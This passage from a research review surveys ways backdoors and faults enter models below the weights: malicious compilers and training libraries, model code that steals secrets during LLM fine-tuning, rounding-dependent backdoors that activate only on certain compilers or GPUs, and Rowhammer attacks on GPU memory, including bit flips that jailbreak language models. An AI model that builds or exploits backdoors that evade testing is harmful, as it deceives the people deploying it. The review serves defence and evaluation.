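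Clifford's team also use the word in a broader sense, for proof that the machine code performs the same computation as the original model. Such a proof need not depend on who made the program or how. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed that such proofs are feasible for single GPU kernels. Their tool, Volta, runs a simple reference version and an optimised version of a kernel on symbols instead of numbers. This gives a formula for each output, and Volta then determines whether the two versions' formulas are equal.

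One of their examples is softmax, a step in language models that turns a list of scores into proportions. The plain version computes

y_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

A faster version, from the widely used FlashAttention method, subtracts the largest score M along the way:

y_i = e^(x_i − M) / Σ_j e^(x_j − M)

The factor e^(−M) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the two are equal for every possible input. A proof is useful against backdoors because it covers all valid inputs, whereas a tester has to guess the trigger. Volta took less than three minutes on each of its benchmarks, which included matrix multiplication, convolution and attention.

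Volta would not have caught ImpNet, because it compares one GPU kernel with another, while ImpNet alters the graph that connects a model's operations. Volta also handles only kernels whose sizes and branches are known in advance, and rejects the rest. It reads PTX, so it does not cover the final translation into the chip's own code. It treats numbers as exact, so it cannot rule out behaviour that depends on rounding.

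"Only provenance" is too strong as a principle, but it is nearly true for a complete model today. Even good compiler provenance has a limit, because Chen and colleagues showed that an unmodified, official compiler can turn a harmless-looking model into a backdoored one.

ImpNet is a laboratory result, and nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a similar attack elsewhere. The closest case is from Protect AI, a security company whose scanner found suspicious branches in models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Childress and colleagues call these the first confirmed compiler-level insertions in one passage, but acknowledge in another that no public analysis has shown that the branches can be triggered. The second description is safer, because a scanner's alert is evidence of an unusual structure, not of a working backdoor.

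### Malicious code in training libraries

Attacks on training, unlike ImpNet, leave the backdoor in the weights.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so that the model learned a hidden task alongside its proper one. They called the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

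| Proper task | Accuracy without and with the backdoor | Hidden task | Success at the hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | 65.3%, 65.3% | Give a fixed wrong label | 99% |
| Judge film reviews | 91.4%, 91.3% | Call a negative review positive | 98% |
| Count faces | 87.3%, 86.9% | Identify four particular people | 62% |

The attack also got past three representative defences of the time, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.9% in the process.

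Anyone who read the altered code could have found the backdoor, but the libraries' own tests would not have. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in the three most popular PyTorch repositories for training checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its value. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) reports the same problem four years later, but it names the same three projects and seems to rely on earlier research, so it is weak evidence that the tests had not changed.

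Their proposed defence uses the computational graph, the record of operations that a framework keeps to compute gradients. Learning a second task adds operations to this record. An expert would check and sign the correct graph once, and the training program would compare the actual graph with it at every step, because an attack can succeed by interfering with only some steps. This works if the attacker controls only the loss code. The extra time and memory could also be a clue, but only to someone who knows how much the training run should use.

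Later work targeted parts of training that are harder to check. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) made the choice non-random. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this cut the precision of one class from 81.7% to 47.1%, meaning that more than half of the images the trained model assigned to that class did not belong there. Overall accuracy stayed within its normal range.

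An auditor who checked the routine's inputs and outputs would have found nothing wrong. The altered routine switched off the expected number of units and left correct values in the others, and any single choice of units could have come up by chance. Recording every choice would expose the pattern but takes a lot of computing resources. The damage is easier to see than the cause, because a tester who measures precision for each class separately would notice the drop. This version also needed the correct label of each training image, which the dropout routine does not normally receive. A version that worked without labels reduced the model to guessing, which any tester would notice.

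Dropout is one of many uses of randomness in training. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined the random-number generators in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and related libraries in *One RNG to Rule Them All*. They found no framework that runs a full set of statistical tests on its generators, and most did not check whether the numbers followed the intended distribution. The generator may also be several layers below the framework. For example, JAX can draw its random numbers through the XLA compiler, which depends on another library.

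RNGGuard, a tool by Prabhu and colleagues, finds the random functions in a library's source and either replaces insecure ones at run time or tests the functions' output as the program runs. Replacement slows the program moderately, and testing slows it a lot. Prabhu and colleagues note that signing systems such as Sigstore can protect a library against later modification, but not against flaws its developers introduced, accidentally or on purpose.

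Tampering with a random number generator can also corrupt a model's evaluation. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on randomised smoothing, a technique that adds noise to an input many times to certify how much change the model can withstand. The tampered generator made the certificate wrong without changing the model.

The most recent demonstration involves language models. Many models on Hugging Face come with their own code, which users run when they load the weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models there require this. They wrote a malicious version of this code that made a model memorise passwords and similar secrets while a user trained it further on private data. The attacker could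 later recover the secrets by asking the model questions.

The researchers planted artificial secrets in the data and recovered more than 98% of them exactly in the main tests, which used a 3-billion-parameter model. The rate fell to 67% when secrets were nearly twice as common. The training loss the owner saw stayed close to normal. Four automated code scanners raised no alerts, and neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.6 Sol identified the attack in 30 reviews. These results support the doubts Clifford's team had about automated audits.

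The malicious code in this attack arrives with the model, where anyone can read it, so the attack is not strictly below the model. But an attacker could hide code in a training library in much the same way. Li and colleagues accept that a person who traced the flow of data by hand might find the code. The attack also slowed training by 13.8%, which an owner with a reliable baseline might notice. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model retains about any one example, stopped the attack completely but removed more than half of what the model gained from the extra training.

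They also suggest monitoring the size of the updates to each layer and the structure of the computational graph, and report that existing frameworks do neither. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had proposed the graph check six years earlier.

### Compilers used for training

None of these training studies altered a compiler. Clifford and colleagues mapped the places where an attacker could insert a backdoor into a machine-learning system. Their map omits compilation for training, although they note beside it that attacks are possible there too. No public study appears to have trained a model with a malicious compiler and measured what ended up in the weights.

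This is a large gap, because developers routinely compile models for training. ImpNet and the library studies suggest that a malicious compiler could leave a backdoor in the weights. But nobody has shown how reliably this attack would work, whether it would work on a large language model, or how visible it would be.

The graph check can miss a backdoor added by the compiler because it relies on the framework's record of what should happen, which is made before the compiler runs. A developer could also run some training steps with and without the compiler and compare the gradients. These would rarely match exactly, even if the compiler added no backdoor, so the developer would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

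## Rounding differences between honest compilers and chips

Even an honest compiler slightly changes the numbers a model produces, because computers round most results and a compiler changes where the rounding happens. These differences are usually far too small to affect how the model behaves. But in 2025 and 2026 several teams showed that an attacker can prepare a model's weights so that these differences make it behave well with one honest compiler or chip and badly with another.

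### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits. Half precision, a 16-bit format, has 11 binary digits. According to Wikipedia's *Half-precision floating-point format*, it can represent every whole number up to 2048 but only the even ones between 2048 and 4096. Adding 2048, 1 and 1 therefore gives two different answers:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

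2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

In the first calculation, 2048 + 1 should be 2049, but this format cannot represent 2049. It lies halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is 0, which is 2048. Adding the second 1 gives 2048 again for the same reason. In the other calculation, the two 1s are added first, and 2048 + 2 is 2050, which the format can represent exactly.

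Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16 the result is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 if they aren't. The true sum is 1.0043. In 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same answer for these numbers, but the order can still change the result for others, such as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

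Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms. A GPU splits the terms among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists several things that change how the terms are grouped, including the GPU's design, the size of the blocks it works on and the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together.

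Compilers affect the grouping too, because they merge operations and sometimes choose a GPU kernel by timing several candidates. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same timing search, run on three types of Nvidia GPU, chose the same kernel on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When the search was repeated on a single GPU, the choice changed for one shape in nine. Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that do most matrix multiplication, also round internally in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

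In a simple example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of the entries in a 100-by-100 grid where every entry is 0.01. There are 10,000 squares of 0.0001 each, so the answer should be 1.

| GPU | Result |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.9999999403953552 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.9999990463256836 |

The A100's answer is the largest number below 1 that the 32-bit format can represent, and the H100's is the 16th largest. Both chips work correctly. The answers differ because the software selected a different GPU kernel for each chip, and the two kernels added the numbers in different orders.

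### Three meanings of "equivalent"

If rounding differences are unavoidable, a compiled model cannot match the original exactly. Chen and colleagues define three standards it might still meet. Let M(x) be the scores the original model gives to each possible label for an input x, and let C(x) be the compiled model's scores. The function argmax picks the label with the highest score.

| Standard | Condition | Inputs it covers |
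|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | M(x) = C(x) | All possible inputs |
| Same decisions | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | All possible inputs |
| Same decisions on the inputs tested | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | A finite sample |

They tested three unmodified compilers (PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime) with three image classifiers, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. For each combination, they compared the original and compiled models on 100 random test images. The scores were never all identical, so every compiler failed the first standard. The largest differences ranged from about 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹². The labels always matched, so every compiler met the third standard.

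A developer wants to meet the second standard but can only check the third. A perfect match on 100 random images is good evidence that the two versions disagree on fewer than about 3% of such images, but it is no evidence about an image someone chose because the versions disagree on it.

Such images lie near a tie. Call the gap between the two highest scores the margin, g, and let Δ be the change in that gap caused by rounding. The label can flip only if

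|Δ| > g

Suppose a model scores a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Changing a score by one millionth does not affect the model's answer. If the scores are 0.5000002 and 0.5000001, the same change can switch the answer from "cat" to "dog".

### A backdoor that an honest compiler activates

Chen and colleagues built a backdoor on this principle. The attacker publishes a model whose weights let a rounding difference determine the output when the input contains a trigger. The trigger has no effect until the user compiles the model with an official compiler. Unlike the attacker in ImpNet, this one does not tamper with the compiler.

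The team tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers, again on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the classifiers assigned the attacker's label to images with the trigger no more often than chance, about 10% of the time with ten labels and 1% with a hundred. After compilation, they nearly always assigned it. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Columbia University's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*, gives the success rate as 100%, but the detailed results range from 96.64% to 100%.

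The two versions agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary images, so a user who compared them on such images would not have discovered the backdoor. The backdoored models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but only someone with a clean version could notice that.

Four established backdoor detectors also rated the models about as normal as clean ones, but they examined the models before compilation, when there was no active backdoor to find. A laboratory that runs such checks only before compilation can therefore miss a backdoor that compilation activates. The result does not show that the detectors would miss the backdoor in the compiled program.

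Testing a compiled model can also miss the backdoor if the compiler or hardware differs from what will be used in deployment. In one experiment, the researchers tuned the backdoor to PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, where it worked 99.79% of the time. In the five other combinations of compiler and hardware, the rate was about 11%, close to chance for a model with ten labels.

The usual supply-chain defences offer little protection against this attack. The weights are exactly the ones the attacker published, so their hash matches. Rebuilding the compiler independently would correctly confirm that it is official. Volta's proofs ignore rounding, and Chen and colleagues point out that existing compiler verification methods check for logic errors, while the compiler in this attack makes none.

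Fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further, cut the backdoor's success on three of the models from essentially 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%. Chance would be about 10%, 10% and 1%, so some of the backdoor survived.

### A backdoor that depends on the GPU

Möller and colleagues showed that a change of chip can have the same effect as a change of compiler. In their scenario, a company develops its software on modest GPUs and runs the finished product on more powerful ones. An attacker supplies a model that misclassifies one chosen image, but only on the production machines. If someone investigates the error on a development machine, the model classifies the image correctly. The image contains no trigger because the production GPU is what triggers the error.

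The researchers compared five Nvidia configurations: an H100, an A100, an A100 in a mode that divides it into virtual GPUs, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For every pair, they made 100 attempts on each of three image classifiers, choosing the target image at random each time. An attempt succeeded if the two devices gave the image different labels.

In 32-bit arithmetic, every attack on the classifier EfficientNet succeeded. Success on the Vision Transformer averaged between 94% and 98%, depending on the device. On ResNet, the attack always succeeded for every pair of devices except the ordinary A100 and the divided A100, where it never worked because the two produced bit-identical results, leaving no difference to exploit. In the two 16-bit formats, the attack succeeded almost every time on all the other pairs. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

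The attack can also make a model err on only one chosen configuration. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts on ResNet and EfficientNet, and in 64% to 93% on the Vision Transformer.

The attack does not scale well to more images. Success stayed above 50% with up to four target images in one model, but the attack was ineffective with larger sets. Each image needs its own near-tie, and the changes that create one can disrupt another or damage the model. The attacker also has to choose the images in advance, whereas Chen and colleagues' backdoor responds to any image that contains the trigger.

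To find out where the difference arose, the researchers ran the first layers of a model on one GPU and the remaining layers on another. In ResNet and EfficientNet, small deviations accumulated over many layers until the predicted label changed, so a defender could not trace the change to a single layer.

They tested four defences:

| Defence | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Add slight noise to the input | Little effect up to about 1,000 rounding steps, then a rapid fall in success |
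| Change the batch size | Success near 100%, 50%, 20% or 0%, depending on the model and the pair of GPUs |
| Run a 32-bit model partly in lower precision | Success fell to about 25% (Vision Transformer), 20% (EfficientNet) and 10% (ResNet) |
| Fine-tune on clean data for a single step | Success fell to 6% (Vision Transformer), 0.3% (ResNet) and 0% (EfficientNet) |

Möller and colleagues recommend active changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, and the numbers support this. Almost any further training disturbs a near-tie. The backdoor in the compiler study was more robust, perhaps because it has to work on many inputs and so cannot depend on the exact position of one of them. After fine-tuning, though, the weights no longer match the publisher's hash, and the user has to test the model again.

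### Did 31 popular models have natural triggers?

Chen and colleagues also tested models that nobody had deliberately altered. They compiled the 100 most downloaded models from Hugging Face with PyTorch and reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them. One model in the sample had been downloaded more than 220 million times.

The researchers made these inputs, although the word "trigger" suggests that someone could stumble on them or that something was hidden in the models. Starting from ordinary photographs, they used the model's gradients to search for inputs on which the two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation flipped the label. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as the flip still worked at least 80% of the time, and called the remaining pixels the trigger.

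These triggers were large. In one example the team could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of an image of the size such models normally use, but had to leave the rest unchanged. The trigger in an ordinary backdoor, by contrast, can be a small patch that an attacker adds to any picture.

The search found inputs on which the original and compiled versions of 31 popular models disagree, so those models fail the second standard, which requires the same decisions on all inputs. The other 69 may fail it too, since an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no such inputs exist. Any classifier has boundaries between its labels, and rounding can change the label of an input that is close enough to a boundary.

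The claim that a trigger keeps working when half the picture is replaced with random pixels is more surprising. That change would normally move the top two scores apart by much more than a millionth, which should break the tie. The claim needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

No attacker chose these inputs, so they are not evidence of backdoors. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) had studied much the same phenomenon in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, constructing inputs that receive conflicting predictions from different numerical libraries, including Intel's, Nvidia's and Apple's. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, their defence adds a tiny amount of noise derived from a secret key, which makes it harder for an attacker without the key to target differences between two libraries. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said the weakness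 "cannot be easily eliminated".

### Security problem or ordinary fragility?

Rounding can change the label a classifier assigns even when no one has tampered with the system. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, found that the order in which a GPU adds numbers can make a classifier mislabel an unchanged input, mostly when that input lies near the boundary between two labels. They estimate that standard tests may overstate a model's robustness by up to 4.6%.

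A rounding difference becomes a security problem when it lets an attacker do something new. It adds little against an untouched model, because attackers can already make adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier, and can often steer the model to a label of their choice. A rounding difference only lets them switch between two labels that the model already scored about equally. The disagreement between machines may still help them if someone relies on a second machine to check the first.

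An attacker gains much more by preparing the model in advance. The attacker designs the weights to exploit an otherwise innocent fragility, using the rounding difference to distinguish the test laboratory from the real deployment. The model then passes an inspection that would have exposed an ordinary backdoor, and the error may vanish when an investigator tries to reproduce it.

Higher precision makes accidental flips rarer because it makes Δ smaller. It helps much less against an attacker, who can make g smaller too, and Möller and colleagues' attack succeeded in 32-bit arithmetic. Bit-identical computation reduces Δ to zero, as it did for ResNet on the two A100 configurations.

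### From classifiers to language models

An image classifier makes one decision per image, while a language model makes one for every token (a word or part of a word), and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The same prompt often produces different text even with greedy decoding, which should give the same text every time because the model always takes the token with the highest score.

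In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model choosing the next word of an answer gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run with a different configuration, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that point on. Across the 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size that the team tried, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers had one of about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations fell to zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the same kind of flip to batching alone, since a prompt can produce different text when the GPU processes it together with others.

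Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on four sets of problems, using an A100, an L40S and an H100. In normal 16-bit arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of the answers differed on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the problems. About 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1 nats, meaning the top token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Rounding typically shifted the margin by 0.06 nats, enough to make the runner-up the top token in a fair number of these cases.

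Small risks per token add up over a long answer. If each token has a probability p of flipping, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.2%, near the low end of what these measurements imply, a 500-token answer has about a 63% chance of diverging. Cooper and colleagues found that a more careful version of this calculation typically predicted their results to within a factor of about 1.5.

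With 32-bit arithmetic, no more than 0.51% of answers differed in any of the tests, but the tests did not identify a level of precision at which flips stop. The share of tokens within a small distance of a tie is roughly proportional to that distance, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth of the flips.

The tests also produced a false alarm. One model's standard prompt format inserts the current date, so a test that ran past midnight gave the GPUs different prompts. The change of date alone made results differ by up to 37.6% between GPUs, which looked just like a hardware effect.

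Language models therefore have plenty of natural near-ties between possible next words, so a differing answer is very weak evidence of tampering. These near-ties don't make the models easy to attack, because most flips are between harmless alternatives such as "know" and "have", and an attacker needs a harmful answer and a harmless one to be nearly tied at the right moment.

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether weights can be prepared to cause this. They altered seven open language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but not the software that runs them. The backdoor worked only when the prompt contained a trigger and the model was run with one of the usual techniques for making models faster. Each task had two possible answers, as in judging whether a film review was positive or whether a robot should carry out an action.

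| How the model ran | Average success of the backdoor |
|---|---|
| PyTorch's compiler | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs, which records and replays GPU work | 61.7% |
| 8-bit integer arithmetic | 95.4% |
| vLLM, a popular serving system, with models prepared for PyTorch's compiler | 55.3% |

So the principle carries over, though less neatly than the image results suggest. A 55% success rate is much less impressive with two possible answers than with a thousand. On some tasks, unaltered models already gave the attacker's answer to most prompts that contained the trigger. The attack was also imperfectly hidden. In a comparison covering two of the tasks, about one in ten prompts with the trigger produced the wrong answer even without the faster software, so an auditor who knew the trigger would have noticed.

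At higher precision, the backdoor still worked 77% of the time with the compiler, but it usually worked without the compiler too, which made it much easier to find in an ordinary test. Adding noise to the model's input cut average success from 85% to 47%, though results varied widely between models. Fine-tuning the later layers on a small set of trusted examples reduced the average to 0.6%, with no model above 2%. A user who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on clean data may therefore remove such a backdoor without knowing it was there.

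These models are small by current standards, and the main experiments cover choices between two answers, not long texts or extended work by agents. Batch sizes in a large commercial service also change from moment to moment with the number of users. In the GPU study, a different batch size sometimes suppressed the backdoor completely and sometimes had no effect. Wang and colleagues report that their backdoor still worked after such changes on one 8-billion-parameter model. It is not yet known how reliably such a backdoor would work in a busy service running a much larger model.

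## Changes to GPU code and memory while a model runs

In almost every attack described so far, the attacker changes a file, whether a compiler, a library, a compiled program or the weights. An attacker can also leave every file alone and change the copy of the code or weights that the GPU is using.

### Clean files, altered code

When a program such as PyTorch needs a routine from cuBLAS, the driver copies the routine's instructions from the library file into the GPU's memory, and the GPU runs that copy. Signatures, hashes and independent rebuilds check only the file. If someone changes the copy later, these checks still pass because the file is still correct.

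The GPU also works from a copy of the weights, but a user can check that copy fairly easily. The user's own program put the weights there, so it can read them back and hash them again while the model runs. Lin and colleagues point out in *GPUBreach* that users cannot check the code on the GPU this way. Tools that measure GPU code at run time try to make such checks possible, but ordinary installations do not include them. Altered library code can also harm every model that calls it, while an altered weight harms only one. Restarting the program should load a fresh copy from disk, which would repair the damage and destroy the evidence.

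An insider who controls the privileged part of the driver could change this code directly. An ordinary program should not be able to, because the GPU keeps each program's memory separate. The published attacks get around this separation with Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips. These chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells packed into rows. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until a bit there flips, even though the program has no permission to access it.

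### One flipped bit in the weights

Researchers have studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, first showed it in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. They tested four banks (sections of memory) on each of three GPUs for 30 hours per bank, with error correction switched off. The RTX A6000, a workstation card, had eight flipped bits. The A100, a data-centre chip, and a laptop RTX 3080 had none.

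Eight bits in a 48-gigabyte card sounds negligible, but one can be enough. A 16-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times larger. A typical small weight changes like this:

0.01 × 2¹⁶ ≈ 655

A bit flip in a weight's exponent can make the weight so large that it outweighs everything the network adds to it, while a flip in the digits changes the weight only slightly. *GPUHammer* reports the effects of four of its flips on five image classifiers, tested with images from ImageNet. Two flips hit the exponent and cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is what a model would score by guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The other two hit the digits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

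These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, although eight attempts were enough on average to destroy nearly all the accuracy. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the victim's program used a memory manager popular in machine learning. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged only because none of the eight flips hit the bit that matters most.

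A new hash of the weights in GPU memory would reveal a flip like this, and so would a short accuracy test.

### One altered instruction in a library

GPUBreach, which the same University of Toronto group published with other colleagues in 2026, instead uses flipped bits to give an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data. That memory also holds the tables that keep each program's data separate, and the program gains access by corrupting its own entries in them. The team recovered another program's secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 runs and also copied the weights of a language model.

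They then changed a single instruction in the loaded copy of cuBLAS and measured the same five image classifiers:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.68% | 0.12% | +1.3% |
| VGG16 | 72.20% | 0.10% | −4.3% |
| ResNet50 | 80.28% | 0.10% | −6.6% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.10% | −2.9% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.90% | 0.10% | −6.6% |

The paper's summary rounds the final accuracy down to 0%. Four of the five models ran slightly faster than before, so a user watching for a slowdown would have seen nothing wrong.

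The team chose the instruction by testing on AlexNet alone, but the same change also ruined the other four models. The library code contained more than 5,000 branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths. None of 1,000 random changes to these branches harmed every model, so an accidental fault in the same code would be unlikely to do so. A deliberate search took less than two hours to find a change that harmed all five.

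Lin and colleagues call this attack stealthy, which fairly describes its cause. The models did not crash, returned valid labels at a normal speed and would have passed any check of their files. The effect, however, is easy to notice, because about 999 answers in 1,000 are wrong. A few test questions with known answers would expose it, but someone would have to put them to the running service, because tests before deployment would be too early.

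The altered instruction made the models fail on all kinds of input. It had no trigger and did not steer them towards an answer of the attacker's choosing, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone can plant a backdoor in running GPU code. It is not evidence against this either, because the team had general access to the GPU's memory and was trying to reduce accuracy, not build a backdoor. One reason to doubt that such a backdoor is possible is that a library routine has little context. Precise tampering with loaded GPU code remains a possibility that no published experiment appears to have tested.

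Precise changes to weights in memory are better established. Lin and colleagues cite a paper by Coalson and others that used flipped bits to jailbreak language models, making them comply with requests they would normally refuse. According to its title, this took at most 25 flips. An accuracy test might miss such a small change, but a new hash of the weights in memory would detect it.

GPUBreach also used the compromised GPU to gain root access, meaning full control of the operating system, on the host computer. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched on. An attacker with root access can also alter the files on disk and the programs that check them. This makes GPUBreach a danger even on a machine with only one user, if that user runs an untrusted program.

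Two other teams reported similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in April 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that both needed the IOMMU to be off, which is a common default. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

### How GPUThor got past error correction

Error-correcting memory (ECC) was the obvious defence, and it stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach. It stores extra check bits with each block of data, chosen so that any two valid blocks differ in at least four places. Its response depends on how many bits have flipped in the same block:

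| Flipped bits | What the block looks like | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closest to the original | Repairs it |
| 2 | Halfway between valid blocks | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 3 | One step from a different valid block | "Repairs" it into the wrong data |

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory works well against random faults, which rarely hit the same block twice, but it is weaker against an attacker who can flip many bits. In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues reported in *GPUThor* that, with ECC off, they flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte in GPUHammer. On the A6000, gaining control of the host took 1.1 minutes, instead of almost 22 hours with the GPUHammer method.

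With so many flips, some landed in the same 16-byte block. The team counted 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards. ECC was off during the count, so these figures indicate the errors ECC would have to handle, not cases where it failed.

The team could test the attack against ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the A4000, A4500 and A5000 did not let them switch ECC on. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that ECC silently turned into wrong data. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack takes over the host from all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

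Each detected error stopped all work on the GPU until someone reset it. The paper reports an average of about one such error per hour of hammering, while The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports one every two hours, based on a single bank. Either rate would make a shared GPU useless to its other users.

The team also gained root access with ECC on. The silent error let them do this even with the IOMMU active, but with the detected errors they managed it only on a machine with the IOMMU off. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. The GPUBreach method, which works with the IOMMU on, was hard to apply in that time, but a simpler attack took less than one millisecond. Preparation took about four days.

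The GPUThor tests assumed a machine with a single user, so they did not show one cloud customer taking over another's work with ECC on. The attacks ended in crashes or control of the host and did not alter a model. An intruder who controlled the host could then alter one, but GPUThor adds no new measurement of how that would affect the model's answers.

### Are data-centre chips affected?

The results so far depend heavily on the type of card:

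| GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Bits flipped; a few errors got past ECC |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Bits flipped with ECC off; not tested with ECC on |
| RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | No flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips with the weaker GPUHammer method |

GDDR6 is ordinary graphics memory, but the chips that train and serve the largest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor. Nobody appears to have published a Rowhammer bit flip in a GPU's HBM. According to The Next Web, Nvidia also found none when it tried the GPUThor patterns on HBM2e cards.

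HBM is still vulnerable in principle. Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, studied six HBM2 chips on special test boards and flipped bits in them. They found that some chips were much more vulnerable than others, and that a modern one contained an undocumented defence. The boards gave them much more direct control of the memory than a GPU program has, so the experiment shows a physical weakness but does not demonstrate a practical attack on a data centre.

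The newer H100 and RTX 5090 also have error correction inside the memory chips themselves. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically. It probably hides single flips, according to Lin and colleagues, but it might not stop several at once. It also makes a test that finds no flips harder to interpret, because bits may be flipping undetected.

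The samples are also small. GPU memory is soldered in place, so researchers need a whole card for each test. Results can vary with the memory's manufacturer and temperature, so finding no bit flips on one card does not rule them out on others of the same model. The evidence therefore supports concern about some workstation cards, which cloud providers also rent out, and much less concern about current data-centre chips.

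### Nvidia's advice and other defences

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised its customers to switch on ECC. It also said that the risk varies with the memory device, platform, design and settings, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Nvidia issued a new notice in August 2026, shortly before the GPUThor paper came out. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, summarises its advice as follows:

- switch on ECC and the IOMMU together
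- use data-centre products where security matters most
- watch for memory errors and unexpected resets
- review who shares each GPU.

OSG adds that ECC is not a complete defence by itself and that a driver update cannot fully fix a hardware weakness.

ECC is still worth having. It slows an A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory, which helps to explain why some providers leave it off. But it blocks the earlier attacks, and it detected 94 of the 95 errors it failed to repair in the GPUThor test. The IOMMU is also worthwhile, but Nvidia's view that it can block or substantially limit the route to the host is somewhat optimistic, since the undetected error let the Toronto team reach the host with the IOMMU on.

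Hammering causes a burst of corrected errors, so monitoring them can give an early warning. Lin and colleagues warn in *GPUThor* that the counter for these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The GPU also records a triple bit flip as a successful repair, so an administrator has to treat an unusual number of repairs as a possible attack.

All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU. The surest precaution available now is to keep untrusted programs off the GPU and not share it between customers who have no reason to trust each other. This is expensive for cloud companies that sell time on shared GPUs, and it does not protect a user whose trusted software turns out to be malicious.

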